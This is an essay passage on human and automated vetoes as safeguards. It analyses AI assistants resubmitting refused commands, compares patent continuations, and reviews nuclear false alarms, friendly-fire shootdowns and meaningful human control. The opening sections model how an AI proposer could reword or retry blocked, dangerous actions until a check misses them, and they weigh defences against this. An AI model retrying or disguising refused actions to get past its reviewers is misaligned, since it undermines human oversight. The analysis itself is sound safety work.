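Claude Code can still retry a blocked command before it reaches its limit of three blocks in a row. If the automated check's 11 percent miss rate applied independently to each attempt, a dangerous command would have about a 30 percent chance of getting through within three attempts.

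#### Keeping a record of refusals

A reviewer who remembers earlier refusals can do better than one who forgets them. In the running example, a proposal that the reviewer approves on first submission has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being a disaster. If the reviewer refused it once and then approved it unchanged, the chance is about 1 in 530. That is well above the break-even point of 1 in 2,000, so the earlier refusal should stand.

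A second independent approval would bring the chance down to about 1 in 5,000. So one sensible rule is to let a refused proposal be resubmitted once, but require two independent approvals, preferably from different people. This rule lets through 10.9 percent of disasters and loses only 0.5 percent of good proposals. The average result is 3.9 units, better than with binding refusals, and only about one proposal in 20 needs extra review.

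The record has to include the reasons for changing a decision. Lemley and Moore point out that patent examiners often withdraw a final rejection after an interview with the applicant. Nobody transcribes these interviews, and the examiner's summary is rarely more than a sentence, so a later reviewer can't tell whether the applicant answered the objection or just outlasted the examiner.

#### Charging for another attempt

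Fees could discourage pointless retries and pay for the work those retries cause. Frakes and Wasserman report that in 2011, examining a patent application cost the patent office about $3,600 on average, while a large company paid $1,090. The office also lost money on requests for continued examination.

In the running example, suppose that the proposer knows which refused proposals are disasters and gains 5 units from any approval. A good proposal has a 95 percent chance of approval when resubmitted, so trying again is worth 4.75 units to the proposer, while a disaster has a 10 percent chance, which makes trying again worth 0.5 units. A fee of 1 unit per resubmission would deter the proposer from resubmitting disasters but not good proposals.

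But if the proposer stood to gain more than 47.5 units from a disaster, any fee high enough to deter it from resubmitting disastrous proposals would also deter it from resubmitting good ones, and 5 percent of the good proposals would be lost. A fee also does little if the proposer can't tell good proposals from disastrous ones. About 98 percent of refused proposals are good, so the proposer would gain by resubmitting them all. A machine will respond to a fee only if its designers make the fee count against the machine's objective.

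#### Allowing only narrower revisions

Lemley and Moore also considered letting applicants revise their claims in a continuation but not broaden them. This would have stopped applicants from using continuations to claim a competitor's later invention. A similar rule might let a programming assistant resubmit a refused command only if the new version touched fewer files or needed fewer permissions. The assistant could still learn from refusals, but mostly by making narrower requests.

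The drawback is that a proposal that was too narrow at first couldn't be corrected by resubmitting it. An inventor might have forgotten to claim part of an invention, or a machine might have asked for too few permissions to finish its task. Proposers would then have a reason to ask for too much at first. A narrow proposal can also cause a disaster, since deleting a single file may be enough.

#### A standard that tightens with each attempt

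A reviewer can allow any number of attempts and still limit the total risk by becoming stricter each time. Suppose the miss rate on attempt k is at most 0.1/k². The total chance that a disaster ever gets approved can't exceed the sum of these rates:

0.1 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = 0.1 × π²/6 ≈ 16.4 percent

If the attempts are independent, the exact figure is 15.7 percent. Tightening more slowly may not be enough. If the miss rate fell only as 0.1/k, the sum of the miss rates would grow without limit, and a disaster would have an even chance of being approved within about 530 attempts.

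A reviewer who applies a stricter standard refuses more good proposals. The table keeps the earlier assumptions about how well the reviewer can tell them from disasters.

| Attempt | Disasters approved on this attempt | Good proposals refused on this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 17% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 57% |

Few good proposals reach the later attempts. If the reviewer judges each attempt independently, only about 0.2 percent of good proposals are rejected three times. With no limit on attempts, the average result is 3.4 units, which is better than the loss of 5 under a fixed standard but slightly worse than the result when refusals are binding. Keeping the total risk within 10 percent would require a miss rate of about 6 percent on the first attempt, which would raise false rejections on that attempt from 5 to about 8 percent.

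More good proposals are lost if the reviewer interprets the same evidence in the same way each time. A proposal that failed a looser standard will then always fail a stricter one, so the 5 percent of good proposals rejected at first are all lost unless the proposer improves them.

The limit on total risk holds even if the reviewer's mistakes are related, as long as the miss rate on each attempt is that low for disastrous proposals the reviewer has already rejected. This condition is hard to meet when the proposer is learning, because a revision may hide the danger better just as the reviewer is trying to be stricter. The reviewer also has to recognise a resubmission to count it. Patent applicants identify their own continuations because they want to keep the earlier filing date. A machine that rewords a refused plan gets no such benefit from mentioning the original, so the system's designers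 have to build in a way to track resubmissions.

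## Nuclear false alarms

In September 1983, a Soviet computer signaled that the United States had launched missiles, and the officer Stanislav Petrov judged it a false alarm. According to NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, his decision may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. If it did, his yes-or-no judgment was worth more than almost anything a machine could find by searching.

But Petrov couldn't launch a missile or veto a launch. He was one of several people who could doubt the warning, and the difference he made depends on what the others would have done. Declassified records show how a similar chain of people responded to the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

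### How an American warning reached the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), described how the warning system worked. Satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, and radars then tracked the missiles. NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command, analysed the data in Colorado and sent its results to three other command posts. One belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, and the others were at the Pentagon and at a reserve site in Maryland. All three also received some data directly from the sensors.

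When the data were threatening or ambiguous, officers at the four posts held a conference. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a real threat, more senior people joined.

| Conference | Who took part | Number in 1979 and 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers | 3,703 routine and 147 for possible threats, up to June 1980 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
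| Missile attack | The president and all senior personnel | None, then or earlier |

Somebody had to decide to escalate a warning to each new level, and only the president could order a launch. If nobody acted, there was no launch, so doing nothing had the same effect as refusing.

Refusing to act on an alarm was safe only if the alarm was false. Missiles from Soviet territory would arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines could arrive sooner. In a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that the president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

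### Test data on a live screen

On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning system. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and the staff could not tell at once that the attack was simulated. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed details that didn't fit a real mass attack. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. A threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes.

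Ten fighters took off during the alarm. So did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president wasn't on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, whereas Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had better information but also a reason to be reassuring.

Accounts also conflict on how the alarm ended. According to a headline from the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD was confident after eight minutes that there was no attack, which fits Brown's memo much better.

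Gates also recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at 3 a.m. by a call from his military assistant, William Odom, who said that about 250 Soviet missiles were coming. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball dates them to June 1980.

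On either date, Brzezinski doesn't seem to have doubted the warning. He wanted confirmation before he woke Carter, but Gates writes that Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. The alarm stopped because people elsewhere had compared the display with the sensors.

### A faulty chip

At about 2:25 a.m. on June 3, 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but within two minutes SAC's duty officer had sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

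This officer had little to decide because his instructions were to alert the crews on any indication of attack. Brown (1980) defended this practice in *False Missile Alerts*. SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air around the clock, so the crews needed to start their engines early to escape a real attack, and they could easily shut them off if the alarm was false.

SAC's display soon cleared, but six minutes after the first alarm it showed 2,020 land-based missiles, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Six minutes later, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, then 220 that had supposedly already landed. The alarm lasted more than half an hour.

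The cause was a 46-cent computer chip. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent out messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own display got its data by another route, so its staff saw correct information but could not tell what the other posts were seeing. The fault returned on June 6, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

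According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The senators judged that the system as a whole had worked, because people corrected the machine's error before anyone did anything irreversible.

Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, is less impressed. He asks why officers who were sure the data were false still called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater describe the conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But it also triggered standard precautions, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Podvig thinks the officers relied too heavily on checklists that gave them no way to say they distrusted the display.

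If the officers had believed the display, the next step would have been to bring in the president. The US war plan had recently gained an option to launch land-based missiles while an attack was still on its way. An order under that option would have depended on the warning being right, and in a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough" for this.

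Scepticism carried the risk of dismissing a real attack. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the officers could have recognised one that began with a burst of nonsense data, and the US Department of Defense memo raises the concern that repeated false alarms might cause a real one to be ignored. The reforms therefore aimed to give officers better evidence. NORAD added a display of what it was sending to the other posts, and under most conditions SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

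### What Petrov decided

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the night of September 26, 1983, when Petrov commanded an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. The computer reported one American missile and then four more. According to Russia Matters, he had ten minutes to decide.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Stanislav Petrov's reasons for judging the 1983 missile warning false. His main reason was that he expected the United States to begin a nuclear war with a barrage, not with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. But the radar would have picked up real missiles only minutes later, so until then he was relying on his judgement about what an attack would look like.

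The early-warning system sent alarms like Petrov's up the chain of command automatically, and he called the command centre above him to insist that this one was false. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* is therefore probably wrong to claim that he averted a panicked retaliation by breaking protocol and not informing his superiors. At least three levels stood between him and a decision on retaliation: the headquarters of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Unlike the commander of an air-defence battery, he had no weapons to fire or hold back.

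The Soviet Union also planned to absorb a first strike and retaliate afterwards. If everyone above Petrov had believed the alarm, the leadership would probably have issued a preliminary command that readied its forces to retaliate. Under the plan, they would have launched the missiles only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which a false alarm can't cause.

That makes it unlikely that Petrov's judgement alone prevented a war, but people don't always follow plans in a crisis. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that some Soviet leaders in 1983 feared a Western first strike under cover of a NATO exercise. American sensors might also have detected Soviet forces preparing to retaliate. When journalists asked in 1980 whether the two sides' alerts could trigger each other, a US defence official would say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as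 the American ones. Petrov didn't know what would happen if he confirmed the alarm, and it remains unknown.

### A research rocket

In January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket that Norway had launched to study the northern lights. Its early path resembled that of a submarine-launched American missile, which could have reached Russia within minutes. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the radar's operators.

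This warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Unlike Petrov, he could have authorised a launch. But there was only one rocket, relations with the United States were fairly good, and the radar soon showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Specialists still disagree about how dangerous the episode was. If Yeltsin had believed the warning, fewer people could have corrected the mistake than in the other three cases. Passing on the notice would have prevented the alarm.

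### Several safeguards in a row

Suppose that four people in turn can stop a false alarm, that each recognises it 90 percent of the time, and that war follows if all four fail. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of war is 1 in 10,000.

If one of the four left, the chance of war would rise to 1 in 1,000, so each person's outcome difference is a reduction of 0.09 percentage points. If all four left, war would be certain, so together they reduce the chance by 99.99 points, though their separate contributions add up to only 0.36. As with two perfect reviewers of the same proposals, small individual figures don't mean the whole group can safely be removed.

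Russia Matters quotes an estimate that a nuclear war at the time could have killed about 100 million people on its first day. Reducing the probability of such a war by 0.09 percentage points would therefore save about 90,000 lives on average. The probabilities here are invented, but they show that Petrov's judgement could have been extremely valuable even if somebody else would almost certainly have stopped the alarm.

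The calculation changes if one person's answer affects the others. Suppose that when the first person wrongly confirms an alarm, each of the other three becomes much readier to believe it and misses the mistake half the time. The chance of war is then

0.1 × 0.5³ = 1.25 percent

This is more than 12 times the chance without the first person, because the other three would then judge the alarm for themselves and miss it only 1 time in 1,000. So adding a reviewer can make things worse if the others defer to that person's approval.

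The safeguards also need independent evidence. In November 1979 and June 1980, officers could compare a false display with sensors that showed nothing. But in October 1979 the error came from a sensor, when a radar on the west coast picked up a falling piece of a rocket and reported a missile launched from a submarine. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

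### The alarms we can study

The White House summary of Brown's 1979 memo told Carter that the system had been vindicated, because people had contained and corrected the errors. But a system that failed one time in ten would usually have produced the same result. Seven months later, after the chip failed, Brown wrote that the new incidents had further weakened his confidence in NORAD's computers.

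The four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 are also weak evidence of safety. If each alarm had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to war, there was a 99.6 percent chance that all four would end safely. At 1 in 100, that chance was 96 percent, and at 1 in 10 it was still 66 percent. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists a fifth conference on June 6, but Podvig thinks this is a mistake.

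These possibilities imply very different annual risks. Such alarms came two or three times a year in that period, so if each had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to war, the yearly risk was 2 to 3 percent. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, the yearly risk was a tenth of that. Anyone estimating the annual risk of accidental war has to choose this probability mostly by judgement. The number of alarms per year isn't stable either, since two of the four came from computer faults that NORAD later tried to eliminate.

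Survivor bias makes the record look more reassuring than it should. If 100 worlds each went through four such alarms, with a 1 in 10 chance of war each time, about 34 would have a nuclear war. In the other 66, historians would write about four alarms that ended well, and some would credit the good sense of the officers on duty. If nobody survived in the 34, every remaining historian would see a record without a nuclear war.

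A nuclear war in 1980 would probably have left some survivors to observe it, so decades without an accidental war are good evidence against a very high annual risk. If the risk were 10 percent a year, the chance of getting through 40 years without a war would be less than 2 percent. If it were 1 percent, the chance would be 67 percent, so the same record can't rule out a risk that low.

Near misses are more informative, because people survive to examine how many safeguards failed and what the remaining ones depended on. The political scientist Scott Sagan took this approach in *The Limits of Safety*. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have gone worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if political tension had been high. He also thought defence officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to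 avoid admitting that parts of the command system were badly designed.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* similarly warns that a false alarm may eventually come when people are ready to believe it. The officers' success in 1979 and 1980 is therefore limited evidence of how they would have done during a crisis. Tension could also make all of them more likely to believe a false alarm at once, so their mistakes would no longer be independent.

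### Promises to keep people in the decision

Governments have since promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

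The 2024 statement was a political declaration, not a treaty. It set up no inspections, and a later government could abandon it without formally withdrawing. It also covers less than the 2022 American policy, because it concerns only the decision itself and not the information behind it.

A human decision can also be a weak safeguard. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, in case an American strike killed its leaders. If certain conditions were met, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles. It isn't clear how much the officers were supposed to question.

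Podvig argues that keeping AI out of the final decision isn't enough, because computers process the information that people decide on. In June 1980, officers gave a good deal of weight to a display of random numbers even though they could check the sensors. He asks us to imagine that they had instead seen a sophisticated AI system's assessment of the situation. An officer who doubted it could still phone NORAD, but the call might not help if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

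## Aircraft shot down by mistake

Three weeks before Petrov dismissed a false report of a nuclear attack, the Soviet military shot down an airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from Alaska to Seoul, killing 269 people. *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, recounts the two events together.

People who operate air defences usually have the power to hold fire. In several well-known cases they had that power but still shot down the wrong aircraft, and not always because of a machine error.

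### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as hostile. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

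The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. The Army introduced it in 1984 with guidance not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and Hawley thinks the Army came out of the war trusting it far too much.

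In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the battery seemed to be the target. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the battery had 60 seconds to decide whether to fire.

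Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that is supposed to answer a coded radio signal automatically, a system known as identification friend or foe. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the shootdown on a faulty transponder in the Tornado and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. That wording suggests that the crew chose to fire. Hawley's account suggests that the battery was in automatic mode and the crew failed to stop it, but they could have prevented the shot in either case.

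Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. The second mistake happened under this arrangement. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but the first available launcher fired automatically. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor shot it down, killing the pilot.

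The standby rule was an improvement on paper, because doing nothing now counted as refusal. But the director gave approval by readying a launcher, and he didn't realise that this counted as approval, so the veto was of little use to him. Hawley thinks he either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

The director could still have aborted the missile. An Army board decided that he had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers the board's judgment unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he attributes it to hindsight.

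### How far the Patriot crews should have trusted the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The friend-or-foe system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Batteries were also poorly connected to other radars and command posts, so a crew could be "very much alone" with its own screen.

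Hawley agrees about the trust and calls it naive. The same Army board criticised training that relied on "rote drills" instead of critical thinking. Hawley had warned about most of this in an unpublished 1992 paper. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Even so, the system had a good record against missiles. The Board counted eight of its nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Hawley counts 11 engagements, of which two hit friendly aircraft and the other nine were against missiles.

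Suppose a crew knew only this figure, and that interceptors always hit. Holding fire would be the better policy only if shooting down a friendly aircraft was more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. The coalition feared chemical warheads, so a missile that got through might have killed far more people than a mistaken shot. Trusting the system was therefore not foolish in itself, but the crews had no way to tell the two mistakes from the nine real missiles.

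A better-informed reviewer could have been very valuable. If the reviewer stopped 80 percent of the mistaken shots and 10 percent of the justified ones, then over 11 engagements like these they would on average save 1.6 aircraft and let 0.9 missiles through. That is a gain if losing an aircraft is at least 56 percent as bad as letting a missile through.

A machine can be right about almost every aircraft it sees and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it proposes to shoot. The two aircraft shot down by mistake were about one in 20,500 of the 41,000 flights, but they were two of the 11 cases in which a person had to decide whether to fire. The Board pointed out that 60 batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown.

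In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, pointed out that the coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. This evidence was independent of the Patriot's classification, but it would have helped only a crew that already doubted that classification, because the system was reporting missiles rather than aircraft. Coyle also argued that the Patriot needed much more restrictive rules if it couldn't tell a plane from a missile. Such rules would not have depended on a crew's doubts.

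After the second shootdown, the Air Force let Patriots fire only when it had authorised the specific shot. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that, so in practice the rule came close to a ban on firing. The Patriots fired no more missiles during the war and shot down no more friendly aircraft. Hawley says that, by luck, no more ballistic missiles came either, so the rule never stopped the Patriots from intercepting one.

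### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried an early version of Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and missiles and helps the crew engage them. The airliner was climbing, but the people watching the display thought it was an F-14 fighter descending to attack.

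The usual account is that the ship's sensors had largely correct data and the crew misread it under stress. A former naval officer interviewed by Texas Standard puts more weight on the display, saying that what people see on a screen can be deceptive. These explanations are compatible, because a system can have correct data and still display it in a way that a frightened crew will misread.

Advice to trust machines less would have suited the Patriot crews, who needed to doubt their system's output. If the usual account is right, it would have been the wrong advice for the crew of the Vincennes, who would have had good reason to hold fire if they had read and believed their own data.

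### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea when it fired two missiles, about a minute apart, at two of the carrier's own F/A-18s. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived, but the jet was lost. The second missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

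The ship had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. That fear was reasonable, and holding fire could have led to the loss of a Navy ship. In TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, an American official said the carrier's group had shot down two real cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time, with reports of more drones in the air.

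The Gettysburg's captain decided to fire, so this was not a machine acting because nobody objected. But much of the equipment that should have informed him was failing. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy investigation's findings. The friend-or-foe system was not working, and the crew on watch didn't know it. The data link that shares aircraft positions had failed repeatedly. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar plane overhead was having radar trouble too.

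A friend-or-foe system that has failed without anyone noticing can be worse than none. Suppose that enemy missiles never answer the system's signal and that friendly aircraft fail to answer 1 time in 100. Silence then multiplies the odds that a target is hostile by 100. If a fault makes friendly aircraft fail to answer half the time, silence only doubles the odds, but a crew that doesn't know about the fault will still multiply them by 100.

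The investigators still found that the captain's decision was imprudent and, given all the information available to him, wrong. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that they also faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology and not voicing concerns.

Several people were in a position to object. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. An order could have prevented the second launch only if it had come within about a minute of the first. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

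*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a post on the blog Station HYPO, makes the further, unconfirmed claim that a Gettysburg operator recognised one of the jets from its radar emissions. The operator apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer system. If that is true, somebody on the ship had the evidence needed to veto the shot, but it never reached the captain.

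Crews learn to speak up by working together, and the Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes. The Navy also found the friend-or-foe fault on other ships and says it has spent more than $55 million fixing problems with Aegis.

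### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On March 2, 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake and that the cause was under investigation.

Suspicion first fell on ground-based defences, including Patriot batteries. It then moved to a Kuwaiti fighter jet, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed the story but could not confirm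 it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites sources who gave a similar account.

A video circulated online seems to show the F/A-18 close enough for its pilot to recognise at least one of the F-15s by sight. But nobody had authenticated the video when The Aviationist published *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026), and it was still unclear whether the pilot had fired by mistake or deliberately.

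The US military doesn't appear to have published final findings. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that figures from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, list all three jets as lost to friendly fire. That classification doesn't show who fired or why.

If a pilot chose the targets and fired, no machine made a proposal for a person to refuse, so the case is not a failed veto over automation. It would be closer to an argument for giving a person or a machine a veto over the pilot. With an automatic identification check that could block a launch, for example, the machine would review the pilot's decision. If a Patriot battery turns out to be responsible, the case belongs with those of 2003. Until the findings are public, it is poor evidence for either side.

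### Comparison with the nuclear alarms

The table compares four of these cases with the nuclear false alarms. It leaves out Kuwait because too little about that case is certain. "Holding back" means not firing, or not ordering retaliation.

| Case | Time available | Independent evidence | Safety of holding back | Trust in the machine | Further checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Minutes | Largely correct data on the ship | Unsafe if the attack was real | Crew misread correct data | Few |
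| Tornado, 2003 | About 60 seconds | Friend-or-foe signal failed | Unsafe if the missile was real | High | Aborting the missile in flight |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Very short | Weak links to other sensors | Unsafe if the missile was real | High | Aborting the missile in flight |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Short | Friend-or-foe system and data link faulty | Unsafe, with real missiles that night | High | Other officers, who gave no order in time |
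| US alarm, November 1979 | Minutes | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Unsafe if real, but precautions were possible | Mixed | Several, up to the president |
| US alarms, June 1980 | Minutes | Sensors showed no attack and displays disagreed | Unsafe if real, but precautions were possible | Mixed | Several, up to the president |
| Petrov, 1983 | About 10 minutes | Ground radar, after a delay | Safer, since the plan was to retaliate after a strike | Low | At least three levels |
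| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Minutes | Radar soon showed the rocket heading away | Unsafe if real | Unclear | Few, since the warning had reached the president |

The number of further checks plausibly explains the different outcomes, especially when combined with the first actions available to the crews. The bomber crews of June 1980 could switch their engines off again, but a Patriot crew that took an alarm seriously, or let the system proceed, launched a missile. The standby rule seemed to offer a similarly harmless first step, but that step launched a missile.

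Independent evidence probably mattered too. The American officers had working sensors to check, while the Patriot crews had little besides the system that had made the mistake. Yet the Vincennes had largely correct data, and the Gettysburg's captain had enough information to make a better decision. Evidence helps only if the person deciding receives it in a form they can understand before firing.

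The nuclear officers also had an easier task in one respect, because every one of their alarms was false. An officer who dismissed them all without looking would have made no mistakes. A Patriot crew that did the same would have spared two aircraft but let nine ballistic missiles through. Some of the difference in outcomes may therefore reflect how often the danger was real rather than how well people judged it.

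Trust is the hardest factor to assess, because investigators usually judge it after they know the outcome. Podvig criticized the officers of June 1980, so if their alarm had ended in disaster, an inquiry might well have described them in the same terms that the Defense Science Board used about Patriot operators.

Eight cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. In the shootdowns, short deadlines, weak or misread evidence and a lack of effective further checks tended to occur together, so any of them might have been decisive. The Norwegian rocket incident ended safely even though few checks remained, which suggests that the number of checks isn't the only factor, but one case can't show what made up for the lack of them.

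The cases are also famous because of how they ended. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines the Patriot errors and three airliners that were shot down.

Navies and armies seldom hold a public inquiry into a crew that correctly held fire, so we don't know how many mistaken shots people have prevented by refusing to fire. Luck also affects the number of aircraft shot down. The second jet over the Red Sea survived because the missile's rocket motor ran out of fuel, not because anyone stopped the attack.

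Simulated engagements would provide better evidence. Researchers could give crews the same mixture of real and false targets and vary the time limit, the quality of the evidence and the number of approvals one at a time. They could then count both the friendly aircraft shot down and the missiles let through. The Army's tests of new Patriot software already provide some evidence of this kind. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still occur in these tests, particularly when operators face unscripted events they have never trained for.

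## Meaningful human control and whether a veto provides it

The Patriot crews in Iraq could hold fire, but they had little information besides what the Patriot gave them to decide when they should. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human approval, argue that this kind of veto isn't enough. They want weapons to meet a standard called meaningful human control.

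*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. Article 36 (2016) later based the standard on two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all, and someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer signals, without understanding the situation, doesn't have control in any substantial sense.

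Roff and Moyes's 2016 briefing paper for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, lists four things that strengthen human control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the aim, the technology and the setting. People should act in time and be able to intervene in time. Someone should be accountable for the result. A veto is one way to intervene, but it doesn't give the user that information or make the technology more predictable.

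Article 36 wants meaningful human control over each attack, because the laws of war require people to judge attacks one at a time. It worries that autonomous weapons will broaden what counts as "an attack". If one approval covered a hundred targets over a week, an officer could approve every attack and still know very little about most of the targets.

Information also goes out of date. Suppose civilians enter a target area at random, about once every ten hours. If a weapon strikes half an hour after an officer approves the attack, the chance that civilians have arrived in the meantime is about 5 percent. If it strikes a day after approval, the chance is about 91 percent. Article 36 therefore thinks that a weapon operating for a long time may need a way for people to stop it.

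### How much control soldiers have now

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, proposed a stricter standard in 2014. A commander would need "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack quickly.

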